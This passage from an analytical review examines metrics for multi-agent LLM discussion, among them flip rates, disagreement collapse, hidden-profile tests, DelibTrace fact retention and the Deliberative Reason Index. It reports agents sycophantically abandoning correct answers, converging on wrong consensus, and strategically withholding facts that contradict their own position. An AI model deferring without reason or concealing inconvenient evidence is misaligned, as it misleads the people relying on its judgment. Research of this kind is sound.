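Seeing its own earlier public statements can influence an agent's answer. *Silent Dissent* reports that one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to its peers 8 per cent of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden. A difference that large could easily obscure the effect of a discussion, so studies that show agents different parts of the record may get very different flip rates.

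### Corrections and corruptions

If a question has a known answer, researchers can separate useful flips from harmful ones. A correction takes an agent from a wrong answer to the right one, and a corruption takes it from the right answer to a wrong one. The agents' average accuracy then changes as follows:

change in accuracy = (corrections − corruptions) / number of answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked these flips in groups of three agents. They combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten ways, including groups of three copies of one model. The agents answered alone, then read each other's answers and reasons and revised their own over two rounds. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, in five repeats. The table compares the majority vote after discussion with the majority vote on the initial answers.

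| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0 | 10 | -8.0 to -0.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 3 | 7 | -12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 | 4 | -6.8 to +4.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest drop was from 40 to 28 per cent, for a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents on MMLU. Many of the smaller changes could be noise, since most of the standard errors are between 1 and 4 points. The models are also small and old.

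Agents made more corruptions than corrections, and most agents that started with a wrong answer stayed wrong. But the balance between corruptions and corrections depends heavily on how many agents are right at the start. Suppose 80 of 100 initial answers are right. If agents abandon 10 per cent of the right answers and correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they make 8 corruptions and 6 corrections. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, even though agents are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. The counts show how the discussion affected accuracy, but the two rates are a better measure of how well the agents handle one another's arguments.

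Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence. Switching may also be partly sensible, because an agent that disagrees with two others has some reason to suspect it made a mistake.

To test whether agents were just seeking agreement, Wynn and colleagues told them they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. Corruptions did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. Either the agents were not changing their answers to reach agreement, or a line in a prompt is too weak to stop them from doing so.

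Larger groups had similar problems. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of ten copies of the same small model. Depending on the model, agents adopted the majority answer at rates of up to 85.5 per cent, and peers' reasons destabilised previously correct reasoning at rates of up to 70 per cent. Voting also discarded correct answers that some agents had found. This loss, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call the oracle gap, reached 32.3 percentage points.

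### Disagreement collapse

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, classify the state of the whole room instead of single flips.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive agreement | All agents give the right answer |
| Negative agreement | All agents agree on a wrong answer |
| Positive disagreement | The agents disagree, and at least one is right |
| Negative disagreement | The agents disagree, and all are wrong |

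Their disagreement collapse rate covers the rooms that start in positive disagreement, where somebody has the right answer and could persuade the rest:

disagreement collapse rate = (rooms that start in positive disagreement but do not end in positive agreement) / (rooms that start in positive disagreement)

Yao and colleagues ran five-round discussions with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Two Llama agents had a collapse rate of 86.4 per cent on CommonsenseQA. They answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 85.0 per cent for a single Llama agent.

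The name is misleading because the rate also counts discussions that end in disagreement. If two agents are still defending different answers after five rounds, the discussion counts as a collapse. Researchers measuring conformity should therefore report negative agreement separately from persistent disagreement.

On MMLU-Pro, adding a third Qwen agent to a pair lowered the collapse rate from 62.7 to 31.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more resilient to sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement for the sake of harmony. Conformity itself could also explain the drop. When two agents disagree, only one can be right, whereas a group of three can start with a correct majority that the remaining agent then joins.

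They also define a negative agreement rate, which they describe as how often an agent abandons a correct position during a disagreement. The printed formula instead measures how often a group in positive disagreement has no correct agent left one round later. If two of three agents are correct and one of them switches to the wrong answer, the formula doesn't count the switch, because the other agent is still correct. The description and the formula match only when the group has a single correct agent.

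To find out whether agents gave up right answers through sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed others without independent reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, this score correlated at 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. The correlation is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the rating criteria include whether the agent changed its response to match the others. Agents that change answers often are therefore likely to score high on both measures.

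Better evidence comes from an experiment in which prompts gave each agent a personality on a scale from 1 (a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees) to 8 (a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first). Depending on their personalities, two Qwen agents got between 82.0 and 83.9 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions right, and they did worst when both were peacemakers. The widest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Sycophancy therefore does some harm, but seems to explain only a small part of the failures. The best combinations often paired a troublemaker with a more agreeable partner, which makes sense because an agent that never yields can't accept a correction.

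### Unanimous wrong answers

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates how often a group settles its disagreements from how often it settles them correctly:

consensus rate = (questions that begin in disagreement and end in consensus) / (questions that begin in disagreement)

consensus correctness rate = (new consensuses on the right answer) / (all new consensuses)

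A group can have a high consensus rate because its agents give in quickly, so that rate means little unless the study also reports the consensus correctness rate.

Wang and colleagues measured how often disagreements between models end in a shared wrong answer. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions and then revised their answers over three rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions and ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9 per cent. The share was 34.8 per cent in law and 12.1 per cent in mathematics, where it may be easier to show that an argument is mistaken.

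The agents finished with a wrong consensus on 586 questions, including those on which they were wrong together from the start, and a correct consensus on 3,434. Consensus was correct about 85 per cent of the time, so it is useful evidence on multiple-choice questions but does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

The agents might have reached the same wrong answers alone, so these figures don't show that discussion caused the errors. Batra and colleagues compared discussion with the same number of rounds of separate reflection, using three small open-weight models. Discussion raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points but improved accuracy over an initial majority vote by at most about one point.

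Stated probabilities can expose some of these mistakes. Three agents may all choose option B while giving it probabilities of only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that flags any question on which the pooled probability of the top answer is below 0.95. The rule flagged 79.4 per cent of the wrong consensuses and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. Because right consensuses are much more common, about two thirds of those flagged would have been right.

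Agents don't always converge. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), a round of debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent on one dataset. Copies of one model often agree before discussion starts, so discussion can do little except disturb that agreement. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents initially disagreed on only 1,048 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions (21 per cent), compared with 47 per cent for the three different models used by Wang and colleagues. A flip rate calculated over all questions will therefore be much lower than one calculated over disputed questions only, even if the agents behave the same way.

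### Convergence in wording

Some tasks have neither an answer key nor a numerical scale. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had language models agree on short labels for the themes of online comments, as social scientists do when they analyse interviews. They chose 500 comments on which human annotators had disagreed. Groups of two, three or five models discussed each comment for between one and five rounds. The 15 combinations of group size and number of rounds produced 7,500 simulated discussions.

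Parfenova and colleagues used several measures that need only the text:

- Code stability is the share of labels that a model leaves unchanged from one round to the next.
- Self-consistency compares the words in a model's consecutive outputs.
- Confidence is the number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "might", divided by the length of the text.
- ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two models' labels, based on the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order.

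Labels became more alike and the language more confident as the discussions went on. With five models and the most detailed instructions, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.62 in one-round discussions and 0.72 in four-round ones. The wording of the task mattered more than the number of rounds. When the prompt asked the models to summarise the comment from a social scientist's perspective, the score after four rounds was 0.32.

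Overlap in wording is a crude measure of agreement because labels with no words in common can mean nearly the same thing ("delivery problems" and "trouble restocking shops"), and labels that share half their words can mean the opposite ("for closure" and "against closure"). Parfenova and colleagues therefore also placed the labels in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and estimated the number of dimensions needed to describe how the labels varied. In groups of three and five models, this number fell over the rounds, most sharply at the first exchange.

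That is stronger evidence that the labels converged in meaning, but it doesn't show why. The models read summaries of earlier turns, so they could have adopted a label because it fitted the comment or just because it appeared in the summary. Since the comments had no correct label, the study also can't show whether the discussion improved the labels. A group may converge by dropping details that only one member noticed.

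### Adding reasons to the count

The process scores of Pitre and colleagues combine stance changes with a rating of the reasons behind them. An LLM judge reads the question, the earlier turns and an agent's new message, and gives the message a quality score q between 0 and 1 for how well it justifies the agent's answer in light of the discussion. Engagement is the average change in stance, weighted by this score:

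engagement = Σ q × |change in stance| / (A × (T − 1))

The sum covers every agent in every round after the first, and T is the number of rounds. In Room A, agent 3 moves by 1 twice, and agent 4 moves by 1 and then 2, for a total of 5. Each of the four agents has two chances to move, so the denominator is 8. If the judge gives every message a 0.8, engagement is 0.8 × 5 / 8 = 0.5.

The movements in Room B are the same as in Room A. If the judge scores the opponents' messages 0.2 because they give no reasons, engagement is 0.125. If the judge instead scores them 0.8 for fluent deference, engagement is 0.5, the same as in Room A. In Room C no agent moves, so engagement is 0.

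Responsiveness is meant to show whether agents change their stances because of one another's arguments. It counts a move if it brings an agent closer to the average stance that the others held in the previous round. In round 1, the average stance of agents 1, 2 and 3 is 0.67. When agent 4 goes from -2 to -1, its distance from that average falls from 2.67 to 1.67, so the move counts. All four moves by the opponents count in both rooms. Pitre and colleagues give only this condition and state that they weight it by q. Averaged over the same eight chances to move that were used for engagement, responsiveness is 0.4 in Room A and either 0.1 or 0.4 in Room B, depending on the judge.

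The condition does not take arguments into account. Agent 1 in Room A gets no credit for devising a delivery plan in response to an objection, because its stance stays at 2. The condition also ignores persuasion by a minority. Suppose agent 3 in Room C finds the point about residents who cannot walk far so convincing that it moves from -1 to -2. The others average 0.33, so agent 3 has moved away from them and scores nothing, even though it responded to what another agent said.

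Influence asymmetry measures domination. Each agent earns q whenever another agent moves closer to the stance it held in the previous round. If pₐ is agent a's share of all these credits, then

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares. Asymmetry is 0 if influence is equal and 1 if one agent has all of it. In Room A, agents 1 to 4 earn 4, 4, 1 and 0 credits, each worth 0.8, which gives an asymmetry of 0.30. Agent 2 earns as much as agent 1, although the delivery plan was agent 1's idea. In Room B the result is again 0.30 whatever the judge thinks, since q cancels out of the shares if all the messages get the same score. In Room C there are no credits to share, so the formula has no value.

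Balance rewards rooms that converge gradually:

balance = (1 − largest fall in spread in one round / total fall in spread) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2))

A reversal is a switch between falling and rising spread. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In Rooms A and B, the spread falls by 1.15 in total, 0.69 of it in round 3, and never rises. Balance is therefore 1 − 0.69/1.15 = 0.40.

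In Room C, both falls are zero and balance is 1, the highest possible score. The agents arguably deserve it, but four agents that ignored one another would get the same score. Balance also depends on the length of the discussion. A room that converges in equal steps scores 0.5 after three rounds and 0.75 after five.

| Measure | Room A | Room B, strict judge (q = 0.2) | Room B, lenient judge (q = 0.8) | Room C |
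|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Influence asymmetry (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | undefined |
| Balance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

Only the judge's weight distinguishes persuasion in Room A from deference in Room B, so with a lenient judge the two rooms score the same on every measure.

### How well the framework works

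The average of the four process scores predicted annotators' preferences and correct answers better than consensus did. Results for the separate scores show the source of this advantage.

| Measure | Agreement with annotators (chance = 0.50) | Rank correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Engagement | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
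| Balance | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Low influence asymmetry | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

Each score did better than the judge alone, so the record of who changed position, and when, seems to add information to the judge's opinion. The average's agreement with annotators was at most 0.03 higher than that of the best single score, and it was slightly lower in two of the eight comparisons. Differences of that size mean little with sixty pairs per domain.

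On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose as these scores went from low to moderate, but several curves flattened or fell at high scores. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can update too much or respond too readily, which fits the corruptions that Wynn and colleagues found.

The framework also includes two outcome measures, stability and group welfare, which on multiple-choice questions mostly reward agreement. On these questions, an agent's answer is stable if no alternative has more support among its peers, and welfare rises when agents agree more at the end of the discussion than at the start. A group that unanimously chose a wrong answer would therefore have perfect stability.

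One of the faults that Pitre and colleagues deliberately introduced, instructing agents to agree without evidence, bears directly on Room B. It reduced engagement by 64 per cent but responsiveness by only 31 per cent. The judge evidently detected much of the empty agreement, at least when GPT-4o agents were told to produce it. It might detect less if agents gave plausible reasons of their own, such as the remarks about noise and air in the altered version of Room B.

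There is also some doubt about what q measures. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answer and forced them to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 48.5 to 65.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the forced answer matched the one they later gave. In those cases, a good argument may have convinced the agents as they read it, but the justification that the judge scores can't have led them to their answer.

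Pitre and colleagues defend the framework on the grounds that each metric detects a specific failure and none measures overall quality. They describe the metrics as "diagnostic tools, not guarantees" and say researchers should read them together. This is a fair answer to many objections. For example, low engagement in Room C does not necessarily mean the discussion was poor, because the high balance shows that nobody gave in, and a researcher who sees both scores knows to look at the transcript.

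The defence works less well for the average used in the main comparisons. If a researcher treats the undefined asymmetry in Room C as no domination, and reverses asymmetry so that higher is better, the four scores average 0.50 in both Room A and Room C. The average therefore hides that the two rooms had opposite kinds of discussion.

Reading the metrics together does not help with Room B either, because balance depends on the stances alone and the other three metrics combine the same stances with scores from the same judge. A partial remedy is to report the weighted engagement score alongside an unweighted one, with every weight set to 1. The unweighted score is 0.625 in both rooms, so any difference in the weighted scores comes entirely from the judge.

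## Measures of which facts survive the discussion

A researcher who decides in advance which facts each agent knows can also tell Room A from Room B by checking how many of those facts the agents told one another.

### Hidden profiles

The method comes from social psychology. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a three-person group choosing between two options. Seven facts favour option A, four equally convincing facts favour option B, and the members know different subsets of these facts.

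| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so each starts out preferring B. They can discover that A has more support only by pooling their facts. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile.

A group can't pass this test just by agreeing, because its members already agree on B and will choose it unanimously if they defer to one another. A group may still pick A by luck, so researchers run many groups and compare them with groups in which every member has all the facts.

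Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best only in the sense that the pooled facts favoured him, since he had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83 per cent of groups chose A. When each member read only two of A's positive attributes but all of his negative ones, 18 per cent of groups chose him, even though participants knew that others might have different information.

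Facts that more members know are more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of four members independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 0.3 probability of coming up, while one that all four know has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

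There is also evidence that the number of unshared facts discussed is a valid measure. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found the same preference for shared facts across many studies.

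### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. When the facts were divided among the members of a group, the group chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. Most tasks have three options, so choosing at random would be correct about 33 per cent of the time.

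The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all 15 models tested. People also find such tasks hard. On three of them, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4 per cent.

To test whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could evidently use the facts once they were stated. Under a milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two facts per round and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0 per cent.

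A more recent model had the same difficulty. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model was right 89.7 per cent of the time with all the facts, but only 24.6 per cent of the time by majority vote after discussion. Agents stated 1.7 per cent of the private facts in full. This probably understates how much they shared, because the text matching used to count facts misses paraphrases. The prompt also limited each message to one or two sentences. Still, a fresh call to the model did worse with the transcript (25.6 per cent) than with no notes (35.9 per cent), so the discussion was misleading.

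Agents may also choose which facts to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a hidden-profile task in which an agent could reveal at most one private fact per round. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, shared facts that supported their own answer and withheld facts that went against it.

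Mansuri and colleagues also modelled when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. In their model, it can do so only if agents hide their disagreement less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is the rate at which agents who go along with the majority also adopt its answer privately. γ is the rate at which agents who see dissent correct a wrong answer, minus the rate at which they abandon a right one. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, then c* is 0.55, so agents must voice their disagreement at least 45 per cent of the time. Across models and prompts, discussion helped less the further the rate of going along with the majority rose above c*.

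### DelibTrace

A hidden profile needs a best option, but a contested question may not have one. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure only whether the facts survive the discussion. Their framework, DelibTrace, covers 710 ethical disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 splits the background of each case into atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own. It merges overlapping facts, leaving about 12 per ethics case and 16 per news case. It then marks a fact as critical if it could influence the answer, which gives about eight critical facts per case.

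Next, GPT-5 groups the facts into four overlapping perspectives that together cover every fact, though none does so alone. Each agent gets one perspective and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions every fact in its perspective. In each of three further rounds, the agents read other agents' posts and write a new paragraph. They are instructed to keep their known facts as far as possible. In the fully connected pattern, every agent reads all the others; in the chain, each reads only its neighbours; and in the tree, each reads the agents directly above and below it.

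After each round, GPT-5 receives the list of facts and picks out those that a post supports. DelibTrace compares them with the facts that the agent started with, using the Jaccard index:

J(X, Y) = (number of facts in both X and Y) / (number of facts in X or Y or both)

In one ethics case, the writer asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding a boyfriend to renew his passport and let him miss their holiday. One agent started with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Its second-round post contained facts 5, 8 and 9. Two of the seven different facts appear in both lists, so the agent scores 2/7, or 0.29.

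DelibTrace averages these scores over the agents. It also computes a score for the whole system, which compares all the facts the agents started with to all those in their latest posts. GPT-5 can only pick facts from the list, and the agents together start with the whole list, so the system score is the share of facts that appear in at least one latest post. The table gives this share for critical facts after three rounds, as a percentage.

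| Model | Ethics: full, tree, chain | News: full, tree, chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5, 35.3, 36.0 | 32.2, 27.6, 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7, 77.4, 77.5 | 64.8, 61.9, 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3, 77.2, 78.1 | 71.5, 70.2, 70.9 |

The choice of model affects how many facts survive far more than which agents read each other's messages. GPT-4.1 may lose more facts partly because it writes less. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

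Agents could lose facts just by rewriting a text several times, so Wan and colleagues used a control called a sealed monologue, in which each agent revises its own post without seeing anyone else's. On news cases, GPT-4.1's retention of critical facts fell by 19.2 percentage points in the monologue and by 67.8 in a fully connected discussion. Interaction therefore accounts for most of the loss, though not necessarily because agents conform. An agent in a discussion also has to reply to the others within its single paragraph, which leaves less room for its own facts.

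Telling agents to be stubborn kept their stances diverse but hardly changed how many facts survived, so measuring convergence cannot replace counting facts. Mixing the three models preserved 59.8 per cent of critical facts in news cases, only 3.6 points more than the average of the three models' separate results under full connection (56.2 per cent). This difference is weak support for Wan and colleagues' suggestion that diverse models slow the loss.

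### Effects on later judgments

To see whether the losses matter, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the facts that at least one agent still mentioned would seriously mislead a reader about the case. GPT-5 judged them seriously misleading in 31.0 per cent of ethics cases and 33.9 per cent of news cases after one round, and in 64.5 and 58.4 per cent after three rounds.

The facts mentioned by every agent were misleading in about 90 per cent of cases or more. This is weak evidence that facts were lost during discussion, because the figure was as high after the first round as after the third, and agents who start with different facts have few in common.

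Another test used ethics cases on which people largely agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full description. After discussion, the majority of agents was wrong in 19.2 per cent of the cases. Wan and colleagues attribute this to lost facts, but other causes are possible. They had selected only cases that the single model got right, so the group could not do better. The agents also started with assigned answers. Running the same discussions with the full list of facts in every prompt would show how many of the errors are due to lost facts.

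They also found that the majority's final answer matched the model's direct answer in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a pull towards the model's prior opinion. However, the model had the full background when it answered directly, so in some of these cases the group may have reached the conclusion that the complete evidence supports.

### What the score counts as a loss

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a summary has to drop some detail, and scoring critical facts separately is meant to allow for this. However, the line between critical and other facts is uncertain. When three people chose the critical fact from a pair, they matched GPT-5's labels 76.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Agreement among the three was 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they identified an agent's stance.

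GPT-5 also does not count facts that a post only partly supports, so an agent that accurately condenses three facts into one sentence may lose credit for all of them. The surviving facts were slightly more abstract than the lost ones (2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale), but good summaries could produce this difference as well as vague ones. The test for misleading omissions is more informative here because it measures what a reader would get wrong.

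Wan and colleagues do not address two other problems. The first is that a fact missing from the latest posts may still be in the transcript. In DelibTrace such a fact is probably gone, because an agent's prompt in later rounds contains its own previous post and those of the agents it reads, but not its original facts. In designs such as Flechtner's, where agents reread the whole discussion, an agent may leave out a fact because everyone has already seen it.

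The agent-level score also penalises agents for learning new facts. In the passport case, the agent did not start with fact 8. Had it ignored that fact, it would have scored 2/6, or 0.33, instead of 0.29. In news cases, a perspective contains on average 3.8 of the 8.2 critical facts. Agents that kept all of theirs and learned all the others would score about 0.46, which Wan and colleagues would count as a loss of more than half.

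False additions do not lower the score, because they are not on the list. Wan and colleagues had to measure them separately when they planted an agent with misinformation in news discussions. The misinformation appeared in 58.9 per cent of the final outputs, and the share of critical facts that survived fell to 19.3 per cent, from 32.2 per cent in their main result for news. They give the figure without the planted agent as 46.5 per cent, but that is their main result for ethics cases.

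Which facts survive can matter more than how many survive. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision problems, each with five facts that support the right answer, three that support a rival and four that are irrelevant, and had small models decide from a shortened record of the discussion. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 13.5 per cent of the time when the record had two more facts for the rival than for the right answer, and 96.2 per cent of the time when it had at least four more for the right answer. A record with three facts for each side has the same survival score as one with five for the right answer and one for the rival, but only the second favours the right answer.

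### Facts in the three rooms

Suppose the agents discussing the street closure start with four facts. Agents 1 and 2 know that cars have hit people on the street, and agents 3 and 4 know that the shops take deliveries at the front door. Only agent 1 knows about the loading bay, and only agent 4 knows that some residents cannot walk far.

In the last round of Room A, agents 1 and 2 mention the accidents, agents 3 and 4 mention the deliveries, and everyone except agent 2 mentions the loading bay. In Room B, agents 1 and 2 mention the accidents and the others mention nothing. In Room C, all four mention the accidents and the residents because they still disagree about them.

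| Score | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System level, last round | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent level, last round | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Share of facts stated in any round | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Room C ranks below Room B on the agent-level score because its agents have learned from one another and stopped repeating what they settled. Counting facts from every round puts Room C first. It also shows that agent 4 in Room A knew about the residents but never mentioned them, which the earlier measures missed.

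These scores are harder to inflate with irrelevant reasons than the DQI. If the opponents in Room B add remarks about noise and air, their scores stay the same, because neither remark is on the list. But an agent that pasted its facts at the end of every message would get a perfect score without answering anyone.

A fairer test would ask agents what they know instead of inferring it from what they last wrote. Stasser and Titus had participants privately write down everything they could remember about the candidates, before and after the discussion. In groups whose members started with different facts, discussion mainly increased recall of the winning candidate's good points, most of which every member had read beforehand.

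After the last round, researchers could also ask each agent to list every fact that bears on the question, using only the messages it could read. They could then report how many of its own facts the agent kept, how many it learned, how many false ones it added, and which side each fact supports. Agent 3 in Room C could list all four facts, which would count as one kept and three learned, and would score 0.25 on the Jaccard index.

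## The Deliberative Reason Index and measures of diversity

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to show whether a group's reasons and choices are consistent, since an agent can list every relevant fact and still rank the options without regard to them. The DRI quantifies meta-consensus, and researchers compute it from questionnaires, without a transcript or a judge.

### From questionnaires to a score

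*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 human forums. Before and after the discussion, participants privately rate about 20 to 40 statements drawn from public debate on the issue, then rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten. The researchers call the statements considerations, whether they express facts, values or attitudes. For the jury on the Bloomfield Track, one statement was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas.

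The calculation compares participants in pairs. Flechtner gives it as

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |r_C − r_P|

Here r_C is the correlation between two participants' ratings of the considerations, and r_P is the correlation between their rankings of the options. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, with 1 meaning the same order and -1 the reverse. The difference between r_C and r_P is the pair's gap. A group scores well if pairs of participants agree on the options to the same degree as they agree on the considerations.

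Suppose three agents rate five statements about the street closure from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) and rank three options.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking in the town is scarce | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shops need deliveries at the front door | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Closure would push traffic into other streets | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Closure would make the air cleaner | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The street is dangerous for people on foot | 5 | 5 | 1 |
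| Rank of full closure | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank of closure with delivery hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of leaving the street open | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With five statements and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences divided by 20. X and Y differ by one point on four statements, so their correlation is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

| Pair | Considerations | Options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
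| X and Y | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| X and Z | -0.1 | -0.5 | 0.4 |
| Y and Z | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so DRI = 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. Y and Z disagree most about the considerations, but their gap is zero because they disagree about the options to the same extent.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same idea geometrically. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on options on the other, and measure its distance from the diagonal. That distance is the gap divided by √2. The twelve jurors on the Bloomfield Track made 66 pairs, and their score rose from -0.07 before the discussion to 0.49 after it. At first, they agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims from both environmental and development interests, which had divided people more than their underlying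 views did.

### Scores at the extremes

A measure should behave sensibly in extreme cases, and this formula doesn't always do so. The table shows its results for two agents.

| Two agents who | r_C | r_P | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give identical answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give wholly unrelated answers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oppose each other on everything | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Share all their reasons but rank the options in reverse | 1 | -1 | -3 |

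The last row contradicts Flechtner's statement that the index runs from -1 to 1. The score can also fall below -1 in larger groups, even though not every pair can hold opposite rankings. For example, five agents who rate all considerations alike but split three to two between opposite rankings score -1.4. This matters little in practice, since Niemeyer and colleagues already describe -0.07 as very low.

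The perfect scores are a bigger problem. Agents with unrelated answers share no understanding. Opposed agents may have worked out exactly why they disagree, or they may be partisans who accept any reason that suits their side. The theory behind the index also requires participants to take every relevant consideration into account, which the formula doesn't measure. An agent can also raise the score by picking an option first and then adjusting its reasons to fit.

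Random answers usually score below 1 because they do not produce correlations of exactly zero. How far below depends on the questionnaire. With 30 statements, random answers would average roughly -0.3 with three options, 0.1 with five and 0.4 with ten. Scores are lower with fewer options because correlations between short rankings vary more by chance. Niemeyer and colleagues report that a simulated random pattern scores near 0, and they warn that scores are strictly comparable only on the same questionnaire.

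The index has since changed. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), which analyses such surveys, uses an "adjusted" formula by default and offers the original as an alternative. The manual prints neither formula, so a paper that reports a DRI should say which version it used. The package also includes a permutation test, which estimates how often chance would produce a score at least as high. If the test shuffles the rankings among participants, a group of identical agents scores 1 after every shuffle, so the test would correctly find no evidence that their reasons explain their choices.

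### Can the index detect conformity?

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, because people who give in to a group change their preferences without changing their minds about the considerations. This widens the gap between how much they agree with others on preferences and how much they agree on considerations. If they changed both, the score would rise, but pairs who still disagreed on both also moved towards the diagonal, where the two levels of agreement are equal. Participants also answered in private, where conforming brings no social reward. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and a control group that filled in the questionnaires without deliberating showed no substantial improvement.

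Rooms A, B and C show how much the DRI depends on whether deferring agents change their answers to one half of the questionnaire or both. Suppose that agents on the same side of the dispute have a correlation of 0.8 on considerations and 1 on options, and that agents on opposite sides start with correlations of -0.2 and -1. The DRI therefore starts at -0.2 in every room.

| Room | What happens across the two sides | r_C | r_P | DRI afterwards |
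|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The delivery plan changes opponents' reasons and rankings | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | Opponents adopt only the majority's ranking | -0.2 | 1 | -0.73 |
| B | Opponents also copy the majority's ratings | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| C | Agents identify the reasons that divide them | -0.6 | -1 | 0.33 |

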